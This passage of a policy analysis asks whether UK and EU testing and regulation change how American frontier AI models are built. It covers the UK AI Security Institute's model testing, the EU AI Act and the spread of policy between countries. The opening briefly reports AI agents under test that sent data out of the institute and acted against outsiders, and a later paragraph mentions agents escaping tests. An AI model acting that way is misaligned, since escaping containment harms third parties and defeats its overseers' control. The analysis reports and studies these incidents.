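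The incident was embarrassing for the institute too. Staff contained it within roughly an hour of discovering it, but by then data had left the institute and the agents had acted against outsiders. A government that tests dangerous models on the open internet takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure. Two frontier developers disclosed similar incidents in their own tests at around the same time, so the problem is not unique to Britain.

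### Have developers changed anything?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British government's own annual report, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. That figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed, and evidence of fixes has to come mainly from the companies.

The clearest such evidence is from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote that one discovery by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the individual weakness.

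Both companies wanted credit for cooperating, and they had no reason to list the reports they had ignored. But a company gains little from inventing a fault in its own product, so it is credible that outside testers found real problems and that the companies fixed some of them. The fixes they describe were to the safeguards around a model, so they don't show that a government test has changed how a company trains the model itself.

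The network simulations and the July incident are weaker evidence that this testing changes models. The institute published what it found, but there is no public account of a developer changing a model in response. Anthropic and OpenAI may have tightened their safeguards without announcing it, or they may have learned little, since both run their own cyber tests.

The timing of one recent delay is not enough on its own to count it as a British success. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company would put off the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, had spoken to him about the pace of progress on 28 November, and the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Burnham about the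 risks on 29 November. But nobody involved appears to have linked the delay to the call or the letter, and a company is unlikely to replan its development over a weekend. Anthropic also had its own reasons for the delay, including the security incidents its models had caused.

The developers probably would have found some of the same faults without a government's help. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that, although companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, the evidence showed that they set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. A government institute has no product to sell, and it can put rival companies' models through the same simulation, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The American institute has only about an eighth of UK AISI's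 budget, so it probably couldn't replace all of this work.

The tests have had a more visible effect on the British government than on any model. In its November letter, the institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for an international agreement. Influencing developers through governments is slower, but it doesn't depend on a company choosing to act on a private report.

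### What the international network adds

The United States was one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American governments had already done with their own institutes that year. It describes the network's work fairly well, since members compare ways of testing models but do not license models or decide together whether a company may release one.

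The institutes have tested models partly through joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare results. The first, in late 2024, used Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The second tested how models behave in different languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information, helping with fraud and carrying out cyberattacks.

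Small differences in how an institute sets up a test can change a model's score. If another institute tests the same model and gets a different answer, the developer can easily dismiss a worrying result. Shared methods make such results harder to dismiss. Several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in countries including the United States, already use Britain's testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think it could become the industry standard.

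But agreement on methods does not give every member access to unreleased models. The institutes could test Llama together because they could download it without anyone's permission. Britain has recently offered other countries more help. Burnham said in November that he was opening up UK AISI's expertise to them. Earlier that month, Britain and Norway agreed to share good testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations.

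It isn't clear how far Britain can take this. A company that lets British testers examine an unreleased model may not want a dozen other governments to see the results, particularly if they show how the model could attack computer systems. Britain may find it easier to share methods and general lessons than the findings its partners most want.

### When Washington asked companies to wait

In September 2026 the White House interrupted the British tests without changing any law. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems first, and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump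 tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* treats the request as a change, and reports that a British official confirmed it had been made.

Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

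The Trump administration then reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the press reports of the request to those of its withdrawal. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because de Zoete had written his letter before the first of those reports. If a company releases a model during such an interruption, testers can still examine it, but they can no longer report a fault before anyone can exploit it.

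According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), American developers can now share models with Britain early without getting into trouble with the administration. But Britain still has no guarantee of early access, because developers don't have to share their models and Washington could make the same request again.

### Does access tie Britain to Washington?

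Privileged access may also make Britain less willing to disagree with the United States. During the United Nations meeting in September, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules for AI, but Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said UK AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

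If Jones is right, early access could easily do more harm than good. It lets Britain report faults in individual models, but a broad agreement might affect every frontier developer. A government that stayed out of such agreements to protect its testing programme would give up that wider influence.

Jones did not think the country had to make that choice. He wanted Britain to sign the proposal and offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it. Burnham's explanation was that Britain would bring Norway's proposal and others together when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This may be a sincere plan, a polite way of avoiding a dispute with Donald Trump, or some of both.

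The events of that autumn suggest that loyalty and access are only loosely connected. Britain's access was interrupted even though it had stayed out of the Norwegian initiative, and the interruption became public in the same week. Britain regained access after Burnham called for global standards at the United Nations, hours after Trump had rejected them there. Britain then signed its statement with Norway in November, and Burnham was still arguing for international guardrails at the end of that month.

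None of this had harmed an American company, though. Trump might tolerate a speech about global standards but react very differently to a British law that could block an American product. The argument that access constrains Britain therefore seems weak when applied to what British ministers can say, but it could still be right about what they are prepared to do. Britain hasn't tested that yet.

### Could Britain require access?

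In September, British officials told AI companies that the country expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times, and threatened to legislate if the companies did not provide it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in October the government announced plans to adjust existing legislation and improve its response to security incidents. On 30 November, Burnham took a much gentler approach than the September threat, asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. By early December, the government had not introduced a law requiring access.

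He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which organisations would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. A hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but an AI developer might not have to report dangerous behaviour by its own models, such as an agent escaping from a test.

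MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with legal powers to obtain models and a duty to report incidents and near misses. A proposed regulator, separate from UK AISI, could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training or testing, and delay or ban a release. The government has not adopted these recommendations.

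Keeping the regulator separate is meant to let UK AISI concentrate on technical work. It might also protect the institute's relationship with developers, who may be less open with testers who can ban their products. The protection would only be partial, because companies would know that the institute's evidence could reach the regulator. Some might then provide only what the law required, whereas now they sometimes offer early versions of their models with the filters turned off.

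If the law required every developer that sells in Britain to allow testing, no company could gain time on its rivals by refusing a test. The duty would also stop a developer from quietly withdrawing after an unwelcome result.

But a British law would have the least effect in a case like Mythos 5.1. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to them. Britain could also try to impose duties on companies with staff in the country. That would give it the most power over Google DeepMind and much less over a developer whose researchers and computers are in America. If the US government told a company to withhold a model and the British government ordered it to hand the model over, the company would have far more to lose by disobeying the US government.

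Incident reports might be easier to obtain, because a company can describe what went wrong without sending anyone its model. The Trump administration's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though it is unclear what legal force that has or whether Britain would see the reports. Britain could therefore require companies to report information they were already collecting for the US government, which should make the requirement cheaper to comply with and harder for Washington to oppose.

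## Do rules made outside the United States change how frontier models are built?

The EU has the kind of law that Britain has only threatened to pass. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers who sell the most capable models in Europe to test them, reduce the worst risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. People outside the EU benefit only if companies follow these rules elsewhere too, or if other countries adopt similar ones. Most of the large American developers have agreed to the EU's procedures, but there is very little evidence that any has trained a model differently as a result.

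### How an EU rule can spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it and wrote about it in a 2012 paper and a 2020 book. Companies may find it simpler to apply an EU rule to everything they sell (the de facto effect), and foreign legislatures may copy the rule into their own law (the de jure effect). The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, had both effects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes how the GDPR changed products in several countries outside the EU, and how California and China later passed data-protection laws that resemble it.

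A company that voluntarily applies EU rules worldwide can stop at any time. If Brazil copies an EU rule into its own law, a Brazilian regulator can enforce it. Copying is therefore more durable than voluntary compliance, but it is slower and needs a willing legislature.

Legislatures may copy an EU rule because they think it is good, or because the EU promotes it through trade talks and standards bodies. Companies that already follow the rule may also lobby for it at home, so that their local competitors have to bear the same costs. Such lobbying seems plausible for AI, since a few large companies dominate the industry. But Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management, that had demonstrably spread this way.

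### Do Bradford's conditions hold for frontier AI?

Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, rules stricter than those elsewhere, customers who can't easily escape the rules, and products that are expensive to make in separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung adapted these conditions to AI in August 2022. The draft AI Act they studied had no special rules for general-purpose models, so some of what follows applies their reasoning to rules added later.

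The EU has about 450 million people, a market no developer would give up lightly. The market's size helps keep companies in Europe, while its share of their total sales affects whether they apply European rules elsewhere. The small number of frontier developers also helps these rules spread, because if they all adopt the same measure at once, none falls behind in the capability race. Google and Facebook did something similar when they applied the EU's code on illegal hate speech worldwide.

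It is harder to be confident about the regulator. The first draft of the Act required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for a large dataset, though later texts softened this. Enforcement of the GDPR has also been uneven. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million, but that year the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Ireland had so many cases because American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck for frontier models by making the Commission's own AI Office responsible for enforcement, but Schwab and colleagues cite an assessment that the Office has too few resources. It has hired outside help, including METR, a research organisation that will support its work on the risk of losing control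 of AI systems.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected American rules to be less strict than European ones. Federal law has been less strict, but California passed its own law on frontier AI in 2025, so the EU's rules now add only the requirements that California's law doesn't include.

Customers inside the EU can't easily avoid the Act, because it covers imported products and few people would leave the EU to get a better model. Customers elsewhere have more choice. An Australian company, for example, can switch to a competitor's model if an EU-compliant one is slower or refuses more requests. Some buyers may see compliance as a sign of quality, as people in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's product-safety mark, but probably only if the compliant model doesn't perform much worse.

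The cost of making two versions depends mostly on how early in development they have to differ, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the "fork". Tesla once reduced what its driver-assistance system could do in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer could just as easily show European users a notice that they are talking to a machine. But if a rule affects the data a model learns from, the developer may have to train a second model. GPT-3, one of the leading models of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and frontier models now cost far more.

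### One version, two versions or none

This example uses invented figures to show how these costs interact. Suppose a developer has revenue of €30 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU, and half of all its revenue is profit before training costs. That profit is €3 billion in the EU and €12 billion elsewhere. A new EU rule requires tests and documents that cost €50 million. It also requires a safeguard that makes the model slightly less useful, which reduces the developer's profit by 1% wherever it is applied.

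| € million a year | One global version | Separate EU version | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before complying | 15,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Tests and documents | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Profit lost in the EU | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Profit lost elsewhere | −120 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of a separate version | 0 | −10 for a filter, −1,000 for a second training run | 0 |
| Profit after complying | 14,800 | 14,910 or 13,920 | 12,000 |

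A separate version for Europe is cheaper unless making it would cost more than the €120 million that the safeguard would lose the company outside Europe. If the safeguard is a filter that the company can switch on for European users, a separate version is cheaper, and only those users get the safeguard. If the company has to build the safeguard in during training, one global version is cheaper by €880 million, and everyone gets it. The cost of tests and documents doesn't affect the choice, because the company pays it either way.

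This also limits how much the EU can ask for. If a second training run cost €1 billion, the company would accept the safeguard everywhere as long as it cost no more than about 8% of profit outside the EU. If it cost more, the company would train a separate European model. It would leave only if the cheapest way of complying cost more than the €3 billion it makes there, so a threat to leave over a modest rule is not very credible.

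The company could also launch each new model in Europe a few months late, or break the rule. A delay would let it sell elsewhere before finishing the European tests, so the EU would have little effect on the pace of releases in other countries. If it broke the rule, it could be fined up to €900 million, because the Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Complying costs €90 million with a European filter or €200 million with a global version. On those figures alone, breaking the rule is cheaper than the filter if the yearly chance of the full fine is below 10%, and cheaper than the global version if it is below 22%. The Commission can also order a model off the market, which could cost the company up to €3 billion a year, so even a small chance of such an order matters.

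### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can argue that the model is an exception. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
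- assess and reduce systemic risks
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay

The Act does not require anyone outside the company to do the testing, so developers can largely examine their own models.

These duties are very general, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that explains which risks it will test for and when it would not go ahead with a model. The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each new model. The risks include help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For some risks, the Code calls for uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without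 it. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only one other document across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, UK AISI's description of its own methods.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

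Companies that sign the Code can use it as evidence that they comply with the law. Only an official EU technical standard would create a legal presumption that they comply, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU passed in 2026, removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. As a result, the most detailed safety rules in the survey apply only to companies that chose to sign up to them.

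The Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act, but not the rules for frontier models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the frontier rules on 2 August 2026, although models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

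It isn't clear whether the Office has yet used those powers against a frontier developer. A few months without enforcement would mean little, since even the GDPR's first large fine, €50 million for Google, came about half a year after that law took effect. If several years pass without a demand that burdens a developer, it will be much harder to believe that the Act is changing models.

It is also hard to tell how much the Code adds. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a safety framework in 2023, before the Act became law, and had already promised much of what the Code contains. The Code may add more for companies that had done less. Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, a promise to a regulator is harder to abandon quietly than one on a company website. That is a reason to expect some effect, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which the Code altered a training run.

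### Can a company confine safety to Europe?

Whether the EU's rules reach other countries depends mainly on how much of the compliance work developers can confine to Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe opposing views on this. Christoph (2026) argues that AI is easier to divide by market than personal data was. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems they used to store and process data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for everyone else. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk assessments only to its European customers, because a second set of documents costs very little compared with the model.

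Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Developers could avoid them outside the EU only by customising the model for each market, which would cost so much that the Code would become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. Christoph partly agrees. He makes an exception for frontier models whose safeguards may eventually require changes to the model, but adds that the EU would have to specify those changes early enough.

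They are partly talking about different measures. A company can keep documents in Europe with almost no effort. It can limit filters on users' requests to Europe almost as easily, because it can usually tell where a user is from their internet address. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this kind of identification to be cheap.

Protection against theft is much harder to limit to one region. If a developer stores copies of the same model in Ireland and Virginia, a thief needs only the less secure one, so protecting the Irish copy alone would be almost pointless. Changes to training are also hard to limit to one region, for the reason given in the worked example.

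Testing a model for the European market makes a global safety improvement more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The developer learns about the same model it sells everywhere else. If the test shows that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company's staff, its investors and the courts may later ask what it did about the risk. But the company could still respond by adding a filter only for European users.

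So Christoph is probably right about most of the paperwork, and Iradukunda about security and training. The Code leaves developers much of the choice between these measures, and a company under competitive pressure will tend to choose the ones that are easy to confine to the EU. An EU rule would be more likely to change models elsewhere if it required a result that filters alone could not achieve. Such a rule would also be more expensive to comply with, and developers would fight it harder.

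Delays in official guidance also make separate versions more likely. Christoph warns that companies build their own temporary arrangements for each country while they wait, and that these become costly to unify later. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expect a company that already sells different versions to keep doing so.

The Act also has a gap that no choice of safeguard can close, because its duties apply only to models that companies place on the EU market. A developer may not have done that if it uses a model only inside its American offices, or sells it only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

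### Have California and New York copied the EU?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also regulate frontier developers. All three laws require companies to have a safety framework and report serious incidents, but their other requirements differ.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers that have revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
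| Risk | Developers must test models and reduce systemic risks | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and keep to it | Much the same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; from 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
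| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's law is stronger as written. It requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, whereas California's law mainly requires them to publish their plans and follow them. The company in the worked example could be fined up to €900 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. But California's law goes further in one respect, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This covers some of the models that may fall outside the EU's law.

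There is little sign that California copied the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that EU rules might spread to California and influence federal law from there. The law California later passed, SB 53, uses a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct equivalents in EU law.

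The timing makes it hard to establish whether California or the EU directly copied the other. California's legislature received the bill in January 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU's Code, and passed it two months after the Code came out. The bill and the Code could easily be similar because both drew on the frameworks that developers had already written for themselves. Siegmann and Anderljung warned more generally that two governments may pass similar laws because they face the same need.

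It is much clearer that New York borrowed from California. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53, and said that it built on California's framework. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). American legislators looking for a law to copy would probably prefer one from another state to one from the EU.

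The EU therefore contributes less than it would if America had no such laws. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay addressed to safety campaigners, Leicht doubts that the Code's gain in transparency over SB 53 was worth the effort. He has a point about transparency, but his comparison leaves out the EU's power to order a model off the market, which neither state has.

The EU's law would also still impose duties on American developers if Congress ever banned state regulation of AI. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in May 2025 (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), but it did not become law.

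### What twenty other governments have done

The best evidence on whether other countries are copying the EU comes from the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, all of which it classes as middle powers. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They divided these into individual provisions on four subjects: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting incidents. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

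Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. Britain's 12 were all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Binding rules on testing are even rarer. Sixteen jurisdictions had some provision on testing, but only 6 of the 136 provisions were binding. The survey concludes that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its own detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation duty that applies to developers. South Korea may therefore be an exception, which is worth checking before relying on the survey's conclusion.

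Even if South Korea has such a duty, it covers fewer models than the EU's. It applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that are also among the most advanced and pose a serious risk. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

Other countries have not widely copied the part of the EU's AI Act that matters most for frontier AI. Several have borrowed its category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted by name its classification of general-purpose models. Chile's government produced a text close to the Act, but two Chilean experts told the researchers that they didn't expect it to go further in its present form. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would also put binding duties on developers, but none has passed. If two or three did, such duties would quickly become more common outside the EU.

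The survey is a working paper, and its numbers have limitations. The researchers chose the countries deliberately, so the 22% doesn't describe the whole world. Each provision counts once, regardless of its importance. The categories are based partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. An AI model extracted most of the provisions, but a researcher checked each one against the original text.

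The survey's main limitation is that legal texts don't show what companies do. Japan has no binding law on the subject, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". And a binding duty may have no effect if nobody enforces it. The survey is good evidence that few countries have followed the EU in law, but much weaker evidence about whether countries' rules change companies' behaviour.

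### Would Washington let the EU enforce a costly rule?

Leicht thinks serious enforcement is unrealistic. He considers the Code an effective tool as far as it goes, but expects the US government to help any developer that finds a rule too burdensome. He also argues that the EU can no longer do what it did with the GDPR. Officials developed that law while few politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted to it before strong opposition formed. AI is now near the top of the political agenda, and the US government is paying close attention to how the EU regulates it.

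Abiri describes an American campaign to persuade allies to loosen their rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

But the EU has continued to fine American technology companies despite pressure from the Trump administration. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, and that December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Donald Trump threatened trade penalties after the first fine. Weeks after the second, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the platform law, from the United States.

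The delays to the AI Act are weaker evidence for Leicht's argument than they may appear. European companies also lobbied for the delays, and the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems while keeping those for frontier models on schedule. If American developers had dictated the timetable, we would expect the EU to have postponed the rules for frontier models instead.

However, a fine for past conduct in advertising is easier to defend than an order to withdraw or retrain a frontier model, which the US government might treat as an attack on a strategic industry. The EU has never issued such an order, so nobody knows how either side would respond. The US would find it harder to punish a group of large markets that made the same demand together, but organising the group would also be harder than acting alone.

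Washington's position is less consistent than Leicht's argument requires. Its own AI task force has told developers to report security incidents, which makes it awkward for Washington to object when the EU asks for similar reports. The administration also gave way within weeks over Britain's access to unreleased models.

American pressure can work without stopping enforcement altogether. In the worked example, a developer that expects at least a 22% chance of the full fine has a financial reason to apply the safeguard everywhere. If American threats reduce that chance to 5%, the developer no longer has that reason unless it also fears losing the European market. A rule that costs it only €10 million a year would still be worth following, because at 5% the expected fine is €45 million.

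Leicht is therefore probably right about the most expensive rules, which include many of those that would change a model most, but he is less convincing about cheap ones. Some cheap measures are also hard to confine to Europe. For example, removing dangerous biological information from the training data may cost a developer little, and the resulting model lacks that information in every country. The EU has a much better chance of getting changes like these than of forcing a company to retrain a finished model against the wishes of the US government.

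## Can debate and law in other English-speaking countries shift American policy?

The EU uses its own law to try to change how American developers behave. Foreign governments can also try to change what the American government asks of those developers, which could cover even models never sold abroad. They have no vote in Congress, so they have to rely on example, argument and news.

Other English-speaking countries could influence the United States through policy spillover, in which a policy in one country changes the law or company practice in another. They could also do so through discourse spillover, in which debate in one country changes what politicians, the press or the public in another discuss or believe. The Anglosphere countries look well placed for both, because Americans can follow their parliaments and newspapers without a translator. But it is much easier to find an American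 policy that came soon after a similar foreign one than to show that the foreign policy caused it. Gilardi (2016) stresses that researchers in this field study the process by which a policy spreads, which is different from policies growing more alike.

### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists call this process policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four mechanisms on the smoking restrictions that the 675 largest American cities adopted between 1975 and 2000:

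- Learning: a government sees that a policy has worked elsewhere and adopts it.
- Imitation: a government copies another because it wants to resemble it, whatever the policy's results.
- Competition: a government considers what it would gain or lose economically, given its neighbours' policies. A city may avoid a smoking ban if diners can easily drive to the next town.
- Coercion: a more powerful government forces or pressures a weaker one.

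They compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. Larger cities were better at learning, worried less about losing business, and were less likely to imitate. Shipan and Volden couldn't observe learning directly, so they measured how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a policy. That measure is reasonable for studying smoking bans, which cities rarely repealed and which researchers had shown to work, but it would be a poor one for AI laws because nobody knows yet which of them work.

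If the same pattern holds between countries, the United States is like the big city and is unlikely to copy Australia in order to resemble it. The United States is also more likely to coerce other countries than to be coerced by them, since *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) associates coercion with powerful states and international lenders that threaten sanctions or promise aid. Competition doesn't help much either, because American politicians worry about losing to China, and a British safety law doesn't slow Chinese developers. Competition might help with rules that are inexpensive to follow, because a company that already has to report incidents in several countries loses little if its own government asks for the same reports.

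Learning is the most promising mechanism, and the one a shared language helps most. A congressional aide can read a British committee's report in an afternoon and phone the person who wrote it. Some researchers and campaign groups also work in both London and Washington. But most AI laws are too new to have results, so for now Americans can probably learn more from other countries' tests and incidents than from their laws.

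### Do American voters care what other countries do?

Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, studied how policies can spread between countries by influencing voters. She argues that politicians can't simply copy the foreign officials they meet, because their own voters constrain them. In her survey experiment on family policy, American respondents shifted their positions substantially when told what the United Nations recommended or what other countries had chosen. In *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion*, Linos explains that politicians can use foreign models to present an ambitious proposal as a mainstream solution with a track record.

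Voters hear mostly about large and nearby countries, and Linos found that wealthy democracies were disproportionately likely to copy the family policies of countries whose news their citizens follow. This gives Britain and Canada an advantage over New Zealand and Ireland in influencing American policy. It also suggests that an Australian policy may need an unusual event behind it before many Americans hear of it.

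Americans may not respond in the same way to foreign AI rules. Many countries have had paid parental leave for decades, so a voter can take its survival as a sign that it works. Rules for frontier AI don't yet have that record. Survey respondents also learn about the foreign example from the survey itself, but in real politics most voters would never hear of it, and those who did would also hear opponents argue that American rules help China.

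Voters' own politics may matter more than the foreign example. In 2020, the United States and Canada closed their shared border to asylum seekers, a policy that Donald Trump and Justin Trudeau both endorsed despite their very different politics. In a large survey experiment that the political scientist Samara Klar helped run, people in both countries judged the closure in line with their own ideology. American states have also become more likely to copy states with similar politics than states nearby. A conservative voter who distrusts regulation may therefore care little that Britain has adopted it.

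Foreign news can also push people away from a policy. Chiang, Kuo and colleagues showed randomly selected people in Japan and Taiwan news reports about a trade agreement between South Korea and China (*What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*). They argue that such news makes some people want a similar policy and turns others against it, depending on whether they already see the foreign country as a peer. Americans may well see Britain or Australia as more of a peer than the EU, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

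American voters also need less persuading about AI than they may have needed about family policy. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. The harder task is to make the subject important enough to voters that politicians act on it. A foreign scandal might help with this more than a foreign law would.

### Did Britain inspire the American safety institute?

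Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced Britain's AI safety institute on 26 October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one in London on 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened. Britain had started work months earlier, as its institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million that spring.

A government is unlikely to plan a new institute in six days, so work on the American one had probably begun before Sunak's speech. The two governments were certainly in contact, since the White House announced at the launch that its institute would share information with the planned British one. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024 and tested an Anthropic model together later that year. This shows that Britain influenced how the American institute worked, but not that the United States created it because of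 Britain.

The American government had its own reasons to want an AI safety institute. In July 2023 the leading developers had promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models. In an executive order on 30 October, President Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines for such tests, and the new institute became part of that agency. The British and American governments were also both reacting to the success of ChatGPT and taking advice from many of the same scientists. Britain's example and its summit probably affected the American institute's name and the date of its announcement more than the decision to create it.

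The case for diffusion is stronger among the countries that followed. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all set up institutes within about a year, mostly under the same name, and joined the same network. None of them had a frontier developer asking for its models to be tested. They may have learned from Britain, or they may have wanted to be included in international discussions, which is closer to imitation.

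The order in which two countries act can be a misleading guide to which one influenced the other. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. But Britain made the change three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris against excessive regulation, so it seems more likely that British ministers were adjusting to the new administration in Washington than that the Americans were copying Britain again.

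### British parliamentarians and superintelligence

By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and members of the House of Lords had backed a campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, organised by ControlAI, a group founded in London. The statement they supported warns that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would endanger national and global security.

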